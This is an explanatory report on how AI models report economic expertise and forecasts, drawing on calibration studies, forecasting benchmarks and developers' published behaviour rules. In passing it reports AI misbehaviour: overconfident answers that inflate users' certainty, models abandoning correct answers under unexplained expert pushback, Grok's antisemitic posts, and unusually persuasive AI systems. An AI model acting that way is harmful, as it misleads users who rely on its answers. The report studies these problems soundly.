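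Getting the same answer from a model several times is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model may be repeating a mistake. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran each version five times. The passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the problems as easier when it was included. Their answers were just as stable with the passage as without it, changing about 0.65 times on average over the five attempts. Akimitsu had set the randomness of the answers to zero, so repetition may reveal more at ordinary settings.

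A model's stated confidence also depends on how a developer asks for it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. The models reported higher confidence in answers labelled as their own, by 18 points when they stated a percentage and by 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "very high". A developer could reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

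Xu and colleagues asked models how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, and had them answer the questions in a separate prompt. Separating the two tasks reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.49 to 0.16 on expert-level chemistry. It slightly increased the error on high-school biology, where GPT-4o was already well calibrated.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still differ a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 on every answer, with an average of 98.5, but was right 83 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on answers with a confidence of 90 or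 more. Its confidence in them averaged 94.5, and 95 per cent were right. When irrelevant documents were added, its confidence in such answers exceeded its accuracy by about five points.

When the folder contained irrelevant documents, 72 per cent of the six models' answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. But the scoring program marked some correct answers as wrong because they used a different format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models were probably less overconfident than they appeared. Provisional rescoring reduced the share to about 50 per cent.

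A related test of factual knowledge, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only in part. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced this rate from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, which also answered slightly more questions correctly. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 50 per cent, 14 points higher than before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

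A model with high accuracy can still have a high hallucination rate. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it gets 22 per cent wrong and leaves about 10 per cent unanswered or half-answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 70 per cent, compared with only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.1 is more likely than any other model tested to give the right figure for a poll, but when it doesn't, it will usually give a wrong figure rather than decline to answer.

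### What a confident answer does to the user

A model's overconfidence matters more if users adopt it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five older models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 per cent (OpenAI's o1) to 60 per cent (GPT-3.5). *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* interprets these figures as percentage points. People who answered a sample of the same problems estimated their accuracy at 70 per cent and were right 66 per cent of the time.

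People were also better calibrated when they were less sure, whereas the models were worse calibrated. When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and about 25 for GPT-4o and o1. So when one of these models expresses a little doubt, a user should doubt the answer much more than the model does.

In a second experiment, participants answered a question, said how sure they were, and could then revise both after seeing a model's answer. Seeing the answer, with or without the model's confidence, raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing both did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone.

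The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure at first. When they saw both the answer and the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who were confident at first changed little. The café owner is asking because they don't know, so they are more like the unsure group.

People can become more accurate and still end up worse off if they are too sure. Sun and colleagues show with a simple economic model that if people invest more when they feel more certain, the losses from overinvesting can exceed the gains from being right more often. An owner deciding whether to sign a lease faces this risk. The problems in the experiment were logic puzzles, and people may be more sceptical about economics. If a developer shows a confidence figure, it could be the share of similar answers that the model has got right in the past. On Sánchez's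 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol would then have shown 83 per cent instead of the 98 per cent it stated.

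## Should a model add its own forecast?

After hearing what economists expect, the café owner may ask, "And what do you think?" A model could decline or give its own estimate alongside the experts'. The value of that estimate depends first on how well models forecast, and much of the early evidence on this is unusable.

### Remembering is not forecasting

Many early studies tested models on past data, as Ren and Wang did with Qwen, so the models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data.

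In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for official figures, giving it little more than the name of the series and the date. Its unemployment figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its October 2023 training cutoff and 0.26 points for later months. Its average error for economic growth rose from 0.15 points before the cutoff to 0.95 after.

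Instructing a model to ignore later information doesn't work either. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly growth would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent for quarters between 2010 and its training cutoff. It was right only 40 per cent of the time for quarters after the cutoff, though there were only about five of them.

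A poor score on past data would be just as hard to interpret as a good one, since the model might have memorized the outcomes and be imitating a forecaster who didn't know them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no instruction can separate skill from memory once the outcomes are in a model's training data. They also warn against adding a few outcomes from after the training data ends as a check, because a small sample can't reveal even a large difference in performance.

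Removing the dates offers little protection. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was given undated snapshots of economic conditions in 147 different months. It named the exact month 81 per cent of the time and came within a month 99 per cent of the time. Two further tests found no sign that its forecasts of consumer confidence used this knowledge. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, similarly concluded that memory did not explain why an earlier model's expectations resembled those of professional forecasters. But such tests can't rule out memory, because a different prompt might elicit it.

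### Two thousand imaginary forecasters

Some researchers have tried to improve a model's forecasts by having it play many experts. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) began with 370 million invented biographies and kept 2,368 describing people who knew about euro-area monetary policy. GPT-4o played each person in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. Each prompt included the date, the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. For comparison, the model also made 100 forecasts per round without a biography.

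The biographies changed the average error by only 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). They also added almost no variety. In a typical round, the standard deviation of the personas' inflation forecasts for the current year was 0.03 points, compared with 0.16 for the real forecasters, and the middle half of the personas all gave the same number.

Iadisernia and Camassa note that Hansen and co-authors, who based their personas on the education and jobs of real survey participants, did find that accuracy fell without the personas. Details about real people may therefore improve accuracy even if invented details don't.

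The median persona was about as accurate as the median economist, but most of that comparison covers years in GPT-4o's training data. Only the last six rounds came after its training cutoff. In those rounds, the median persona's average error for current-year unemployment was 0.05 points, compared with 0.15 for the economists, but its error for inflation was 0.10, compared with 0.01. The six rounds also amount to fewer than six independent tests, because all four surveys in 2024 collected forecasts of the same annual figure for 2024, so one good guess could count four times.

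### Nowcasts before the answer exists

A fair test needs outcomes that nobody knows yet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, LiveMacroEval, in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3) gave hourly nowcasts of each of 16 American indicators until its official figure was released. The main test covered figures released between December 2025 and early May 2026.

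The researchers compared the models with nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, which covered output, inflation and unemployment. For all 16 indicators, they also used the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists in the week before each release. As a minimum standard, they used a simple statistical model that extrapolated each series from its own past.

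Their first measure, the LiveMacro Score, is based on the stock market. Share prices react to the difference between an official figure and what economists expected, so the researchers used historical data to estimate how strongly shares respond to a surprise in each indicator. They then used each model's nowcast to predict how shares would move between five minutes before the release and 30 minutes after it. The score is

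(consensus error − model error) ÷ (consensus error + model error)

where each error is the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual share price movements. The consensus always predicts no movement, because it expects no surprise.

Suppose economists expect inflation of 2.7 per cent, a model forecasts 2.9, and inflation 0.2 points above expectations usually lowers share prices by 1 per cent. The model's forecast then implies a 1 per cent fall in share prices, and the consensus implies no change. If shares fall by 0.6 per cent, the model's squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, and the consensus's is 0.6², or 0.36. The model's score is the difference between these squared errors divided by their sum, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.38. A perfect forecast would score 1, and one as accurate as the consensus would score 0.

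GPT-5 scored 0.004, a statistical tie with the Bloomberg consensus. The other three models scored below the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Qwen3 beat the simple statistical model, and the smaller Qwen3 matched it.

Matching the consensus is a good result because the consensus is hard to beat. But share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the official figure. This noise adds to both errors in the formula and pulls every score towards zero, so two forecasters can look closer on this measure than they are. The sample is also small, with roughly 50 releases per model.

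The overall tie also hides large differences between parts of the economy:

| Group | Indicators | Models compared with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | Output, industrial production, durable goods orders, manufacturing survey | Better, led by GPT-5 |
| Housing | Building permits, housing starts, new and existing home sales | Better, led by the larger Qwen3 |
| Labour market | Payrolls, unemployment rate | About the same |
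| Demand and inflation | Three price indices, consumer spending, retail sales, services survey | Worse, except GPT-5, which was about level |

Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87 per cent of the average model's shortfall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models did better on housing and production because related data come out frequently, while economists have long specialised in inflation.

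The second measure, the LiveBetting Score, uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket. Every hour, a simulated trader bets one dollar that the official figure will fall in the range containing the model's latest nowcast. At a price of 25 cents, a correct bet pays four dollars. A correct bet therefore earns the most when Polymarket traders thought that range was unlikely.

All four models made money betting on output, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. The best model also beat the Chicago Fed on unemployment. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every model. The betting results cover two months of targets, so they rest on at most two outcomes per indicator. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on output in one window, for example, but they all depended on a single official figure.

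### Did the models copy the economists?

A model that repeated the Bloomberg consensus would have a LiveMacro Score of exactly zero, and GPT-5's score was almost the same. The models' instructions also included looking for "expert consensus". Zhao and colleagues therefore ran three tests for copying.

The median gap between a model's last nowcast and the consensus was 0.42 times the typical surprise for that indicator, and the gap did not shrink steadily as the release approached. Models' and economists' revisions to their output and inflation forecasts were only weakly correlated. The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.11, and half of the 20 correlations were negative. GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the times when the Federal Reserve banks updated their nowcasts.

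These results make wholesale copying of the consensus very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against partial copying, since a model that averaged the consensus with its own guess would still produce a different forecast. In a later sample of GPT-5's explanations, 62 per cent of citations were to official statistical sources and 5 per cent were to the two main websites that publish consensus forecasts.

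Departing from the consensus helps only if the departures are small enough or usually in the right direction. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team in which one copy did the research and another checked it. The single model scored −0.080 and the team 0.020. The single model departed from the consensus by 0.97 units on average, while the actual results differed from it by an average of 0.62. It got the direction right only 38 per cent of the time. The team departed by 0.26 units on average and was right 54 per cent of the time.

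A simplified calculation shows how hard it is to gain from disagreeing. Suppose the official figure always lands 0.62 units from the consensus, and a model departs by *d* units in the right direction with probability *h*. Compared with repeating the consensus, its expected squared error changes by

*d*² − 1.24*d*(2*h* − 1)

With *h* at 54 per cent, the model gains only if *d* is below about 0.10. The team departed by more than twice that, so it probably scored positively because it was right about the larger or more important surprises. Two months of releases is too little data to tell whether that was skill.

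OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025. The results are probably a low estimate of what the best models can do now, though nobody has run the full test on the newer models.

### General forecasting contests

More recent evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs a regular Cup on world events that is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer contest on 20 August 2026. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time one had won. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

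Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. However, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

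Metaculus included questions on the economy and business in its spring contest but published no separate result for them. It did separate results by question type, and the bots were ahead by 3.47 points on 21 questions that asked for a number and behind by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions. This is mildly encouraging because many economic questions ask for a number, but Metaculus advises against relying on such small samples.

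The winning bots are also quite different from the chatbot on the café owner's phone. The spring winner ran several research tools at once, used different models and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus's own bots, which give a single model a summary of the news and a standard prompt, all finished outside the top ten.

A third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best systems were probably level with elite human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair because the two groups answered different questions and the Institute had to adjust for difficulty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,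 some forecasters complained that AI's advantage on financial questions came from access to data rather than judgement, but the café owner would benefit from a better forecast either way.

### The case for giving an estimate

The evidence supports letting the best models give their own short-run forecasts, at least where a developer has tested them. Averaging a model's forecast with the consensus can improve on the consensus even when the model is no more accurate. If their errors are of the same typical size, averaging reduces the error variance by 10 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, but by only 2.5 per cent when the correlation is 0.95.

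A model can also update faster than a survey. GPT-5's nowcast for March 2026 inflation stayed near 2.7 per cent until 8 April, when it rose to about 3 per cent. That day, a report showed falling petrol stocks and the Federal Reserve released minutes that mentioned inflation risks. The official figure, released two days later, was 3.3 per cent. But an appendix to the same study puts the nowcasts before that release at roughly 2.6 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the rise GPT-5 caught.

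Candour is another reason for a model to give its own forecast. A model that reads a poll, adjusts the figure in light of recent news and then writes "economists put the risk at 30 per cent" has attributed its own opinion to economists. Giving the two numbers separately would avoid this. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) takes a similar approach to political events, giving separate probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. It also warns that the forecasts have different dates. A later forecast can look better just because it uses newer information.

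### Herding, reach and checking

An extra estimate can make a forecast look better supported than it is. If a model adjusts the economists' 30 per cent to 31, the owner may think that two forecasters agree, when the second has mostly repeated the first. Asking another model is a weak check, because models tend to share errors.

A model is sometimes unlikely to improve on an existing forecast, such as a market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A model that knows of a well-traded market on the owner's question should probably quote the price before offering its own view.

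Herding could damage the surveys too. If all 41 economists on a panel began consulting the same model, and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.5 to 0.7, their average would be worth about 1.4 independent forecasters instead of two. Models that later used the survey would treat some of their own earlier errors as expert opinion.

A popular model's estimate also reaches far more people than any economist's, and it may be unusually persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because they could supply more information faster. Those systems were trying to persuade, which a model giving a forecast need not do. But a forecast with a page of supporting facts could still influence the owner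 more than its accuracy justifies.

In one LiveMacroEval explanation, GPT-5 started with quarterly output of $24,066 billion and a growth rate of 1.3 per cent a year. It applied the whole year's growth to a single quarter and got $24,379 billion, when the right answer was about $24,144 billion. It then cited mixed signals as a reason to "shave modestly" and forecast $24,050 billion, which implies a slight contraction instead of growth. Zhao and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-5's calculations were arithmetically correct, but their check would have missed the error in the growth calculation, because 24,066 multiplied by 1.013 is 24,379.

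Readers therefore need a track record, but models are seldom used long enough to establish one. The Philadelphia Fed can follow a forecaster for decades, whereas developers replace a model within months. By the time researchers have scored a model's forecasts, most people may be using its successor. A developer could publish each version's dated forecasts, but the old version's record would be only weak evidence of the new one's accuracy.

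### Next month and the next decade

This problem is more serious for some questions than for others. LiveMacroEval covers 16 indicators with about 184 official figures a year, so a developer can learn within months whether a new model's nowcasts are accurate. If the café owner asks what next week's unemployment figure will be, a tested model can reasonably give its own forecast and its typical past error alongside the consensus.

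A forecast of a recession next year is harder to check, because recessions are rare and the NBER committee announces them late. A model could still give a probability, but success with nowcasts wouldn't show that the probability deserved much weight, because a recession forecast depends on events that haven't happened, while most of the data needed for a nowcast already exist.

A model cannot build a track record of forecasting how a higher minimum wage affects jobs over ten years. Its "own estimate" would be a summary of studies it had read, perhaps a biased one, since models have been poor at recognising findings of no effect. The owner would learn more from the range of published estimates and the reasons they differ. If the model gives some studies more weight than others, it can explain why, and the owner can show that argument to an economist who disagrees.

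## What have developers and governments told models to do?

How a model answers the café owner depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat disputed questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document describing the behaviour they want from their models, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys. Economics is a small part of what these rules cover, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply them to one question.

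Suppose the owner, who buys imported coffee beans, asks, "Do tariffs lower employment?" The answer depends on which tariff and whose jobs, because a tariff on steel can add jobs at steel mills and cut them at factories that buy steel. Economists do not agree even on narrow versions of the question. In the Clark Center's poll on solar tariffs and clean-technology jobs, 38 per cent of the US panel were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed.

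### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. On political and social topics, Claude should by default try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A lack of either kind is enough, so if economists agreed that a steel tariff would reduce total employment, Claude could say so plainly but should still present several perspectives on whether the tariff was worth it, because people value steelworkers' jobs and cheap imports differently.

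The constitution's rules on honesty support firmer answers. Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and its confidence should follow the evidence even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. If a trade ministry announced on weak evidence that a tariff would create thousands of jobs, Claude should sound less sure than the ministry. It could also disagree with most economists. How often it should do so depends on how good its reasons tend to be. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked alone on nowcasts, its departures from the economists' consensus were usually in the wrong direction, though Anthropic's newer models may do better.

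Askell and colleagues also forbid "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude would break this rule by writing "It's complicated, and economists disagree" to avoid an argument about tariffs. The same sentence would be acceptable, though not very helpful, as an honest summary of the evidence. Readers can't tell Claude's motive from the answer alone. Their best clue would be whether Claude is vaguer about tariffs than about equally uncertain but uncontroversial questions.

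A less conspicuous rule may matter more for reporting polls. Claude must not create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". The most common answer to the Clark Center's question on retaliatory tariffs was "agree", but most of those who voted did not agree. A model that reported only the most common answer would be telling the truth but would probably break this rule. Strictly applied, the rule means a model could report the majority view alone only if the minority were too small to change the reader's impression.

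Askell and colleagues' last concern is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want to avoid "a homogenization of views", and suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose a response that would work as a policy for all of them. The 1,000 people asking about tariffs might include steelworkers, importers and students. Giving them the range of findings and explaining why the findings differ would leave them more room to reach different conclusions than a one-word verdict, which would push them all in the same direction. Claude may still share its views and call false claims false, so this concern does not excuse a vague answer.

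### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that on factual questions, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Where a topic has several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This instruction rules out false balance if followed closely. OpenAI had already made objectivity the default by February 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

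However, a view can be more or less widely accepted than the evidence for it warrants. Many economists may hold a view because they have all read the same few studies. It also matters whose acceptance counts. Households and economists often disagree about policy, so a model that weighted views by public opinion would describe many economic debates very differently from one that weighted them by economists' opinions.

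OpenAI illustrates the rule with the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The sample answer has 54 words on the benefits of higher taxes and 64 on the drawbacks, then a sentence about balancing revenue, economic effects and fairness. This balance is reasonable for a recommendation, but the answer also makes empirical claims, such as that higher taxes may drive wealth abroad, without indicating how large the effect is or how many economists expect it. If a model copied this pattern for the tariff question, it would write one paragraph about protected jobs and another about higher costs, and the owner would not learn which effect is bigger.

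The tariff question also falls under two of OpenAI's headings. It is a factual question, so the model should emphasise the best-supported position. But estimating the effect of a past tariff requires a counterfactual, and OpenAI lists "historical counterfactuals" among the things that nobody can answer definitively. A sensible answer would give the best-supported estimate and explain why it is uncertain.

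Under OpenAI's guidance, a model should convey uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. This covers an owner deciding whether to sign a lease. By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and should not put percentages or confidence intervals on its own uncertainty unless asked. It can still report how experts' views are divided, because "Thirty-eight per cent of the panel were uncertain" describes a poll, not the model's confidence. OpenAI also encourages ranges for uncertain quantities where appropriate.

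One argument against the default of avoiding percentages is that "it might be" could mean 30 per cent to one owner and 60 to another. On the other hand, models' stated percentages are often poorly calibrated, and a precise number that is wrong can do more harm than a loose phrase.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of an answer from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order seems sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because two scoring methods consistent with it can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a confident answer earns 2.8 points on average, a hedged one 2.4 and no answer 2, so the model should sound certain. Under the Brier score,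 if a confident answer counts as 100 per cent, a hedged one as 70 and no answer as 50, the expected penalties are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.25, so the model should hedge.

One instruction is that a model asked for its opinion should present it as "inherently subjective" rather than as uncertain. That suits a question about films but fits economics badly. If the café owner asks what the model thinks a tariff will do to employment, the answer is an estimate that can be right or wrong, and calling it subjective would hide that.

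These passages date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 mostly concerned teenagers. Another on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may affect how models express uncertainty, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification applies directly to the café owner's original question, in which the owner assumed a recession was coming. Neither update's notes mention a change to the passages on objectivity.

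### Who can switch the rules off

The café owner may use either company's model through someone else's product, such as an accounting app or a trade association's website. Businesses that build such products can change some of the model's defaults. Askell and colleagues allow them to turn off balanced perspectives, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI gives an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A steel producers' chatbot could therefore present only the case for tariffs.

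Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they stop developers from using models to mislead people. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude itself must refuse to give users false information that could deceive them, so it could argue for tariffs but should not invent a poll to support them. OpenAI generally wants its model to follow a developer's instructions "without trying to police the truth" and relies on separate usage policies to stop developers from misleading people. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

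Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI says its document is partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. So the rules are a better guide to what each company would consider a mistake than to what a model will write.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published less. Under Google's public guidance, its Gemini app should present several viewpoints on politically divisive topics in a balanced way, unless the user wants a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Neither statement specifies how much room each viewpoint should get. "Both sides" is riskier for the tariff question because it suggests two positions of similar standing, when the largest group in the solar poll was uncertain.

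In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published the instructions that its Grok chatbot receives before each conversation. In one version from that July, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or statistics, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. xAI also encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. For the tariff question, "all parties" would include unions, importers and politicians as well as economists, which would give a good picture of the political argument but not of what experts think.

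### The US government's order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It covers only language models that federal agencies buy, but it could also affect the models the public uses, because a developer may not want to train a separate model for government.

The order sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless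 the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A federal employee who asks about tariffs and employment should therefore get an answer that mentions the conflicting evidence. Information about the economy is nearly always incomplete, so this requirement applies to almost every economic question. A single sentence of caution seems enough to satisfy it. The order does not require a model to report how many experts hold each view.

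Tariffs are also a central policy of the administration that issued the order. A model that reports evidence of job losses follows the first principle, but an official who dislikes the answer could say it violates the second. The order calls for contracts that make the supplier pay the cost of removing its model if the government ends the contract over a violation. That gives a cautious developer a reason to make answers about tariffs vaguer than the evidence warrants, which Anthropic's rule on cowardice forbids.

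The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, reduced this risk in guidance it issued in December 2025. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report bad answers. A supplier can show good faith through its published rules and tests, without an official having to decide the right answer on tariffs. A president can revoke an order and the budget office can replace its guidance, so a supplier would need to check that both are still in force before signing a contract.

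### Experts, majorities and track records

None of these rules defines an expert. OpenAI refers to "reliable sources" and Askell and colleagues to "experts". For the tariff question, those words could cover academic economists, trade specialists, business forecasters or a government's own advisers, and the answer can change depending on which group a model chooses. Many economists on a Clark Center panel don't study trade. A ministry's advisers know the subject, but they work for people with a stake in the result.

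The rules also don't specify how large a majority makes a consensus. On the solar tariffs, no answer won a majority, so most people would agree that there was no consensus. It is harder to classify a poll in which 65 per cent agree, 25 per cent are uncertain and 10 per cent disagree. One model could report that as a consensus in one sentence, another could treat it as a dispute and present several perspectives, and both would be following Anthropic's default.

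The passages on balance and objectivity don't mention past accuracy either. OpenAI's "evidential support" could perhaps include a forecaster's record, and Claude's "good reason" to disagree with experts could be that they have been wrong before. But a model that ignored track records would break neither rule. This omission hardly matters for the effect of tariffs on employment, because so few economists have a usable record on causal claims. It does matter for a recession forecast, where it lets the developer choose between a plain average and a weighted one without telling anyone.

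### Judgement or a stated rule?

Anthropic left most such gaps on purpose. When it announced the constitution, it argued that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour to apply them to new situations, and that people often apply specific rules badly in cases nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues add that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when it wouldn't benefit the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A model trained to add "economists disagree" to every economic answer could similarly learn to hedge on everything, even New York's building rules, on which economists were nearly unanimous.

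A stronger argument for judgement is that no simple threshold sorts polls of economists correctly. Suppose a developer defined a consensus as 75 per cent of votes for one side. In the Clark Center's 2012 poll on the Federal Reserve's new policies, only 54 per cent disagreed with the statement, but nobody agreed with it. The rule would classify this as a dispute, although a careful reader can see at once what the panel thought. The developer could add a clause for such cases, but then another poll would require another clause.

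The best argument for a stated rule is that without one, nobody can show that a model is being inconsistent. A model might describe 65 per cent support as "most economists agree" on free trade and as "economists are divided" on rent control. Each description is defensible, but the pattern would tilt millions of answers in one direction, perhaps without anyone at the company intending it. With a published threshold, a critic could call the second answer an error. OpenAI makes a similar case for public rules in general. They help people tell a bug from intended behavior, and the company can't change them without changing the text. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values.

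Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, transparent and testable than a model's own judgement. Askell and colleagues would prefer rules when errors would do serious harm, when a model's judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last two conditions seem to apply to reports of what economists think. Tang and Lin found that some models abandon correct answers when a supposed expert objects without giving a reason, and governments, companies and campaigners all stand to gain from how a popular model describes the evidence on tariffs.

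A rule for reporting expert opinion could avoid defining consensus by requiring the model to give the share of economists behind each answer, the question they answered, and the date. The café owner could then decide whether 65 per cent is a lot. That would work for both the solar tariffs and the Federal Reserve's policies. But it would not work for the owner's actual question, whether tariffs in general lower employment, unless someone had polled economists on it. Without such a poll, the model would have to judge which narrower polls and studies came closest.

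## How can an answer on a contested question be scored?

A developer who tells a model to give the share of economists behind each answer still needs to check how well it does so. The simplest check, which Gürdal and Torul used on 15 models, is whether an answer matches the economists' most common vote. That isn't enough on contested questions, because two answers can both match that vote and still give the café owner very different ideas of what economists think.

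### Two answers that match the same vote

Suppose a panel votes on whether a higher minimum wage would noticeably reduce employment. Answer A reports only the majority view, saying "economists agree" and giving no figures. Answer B reports how the votes were split, but its figures are slightly inaccurate.

| Share of votes (%) | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
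| Panel | 5 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer B | 5 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 15 |

"Agree" is the most common vote in every row, so a test that only counts matches gives both answers full marks, even though answer A leaves out the half of the panel that did not agree.

The **ranked probability score** distinguishes between the two answers. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the answer's running total of shares and the panel's, taken at each step from left to right. Lower scores are better.

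| Running total | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's squared gap | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| B's squared gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |

Answer A scores 0.325 and answer B scores 0.0025. The answer "economists are uncertain" would also score 0.325, because exactly half the panel voted "uncertain" or lower. That answer would fail the modal-vote test, even though it is no further from the panel's views than answer A.

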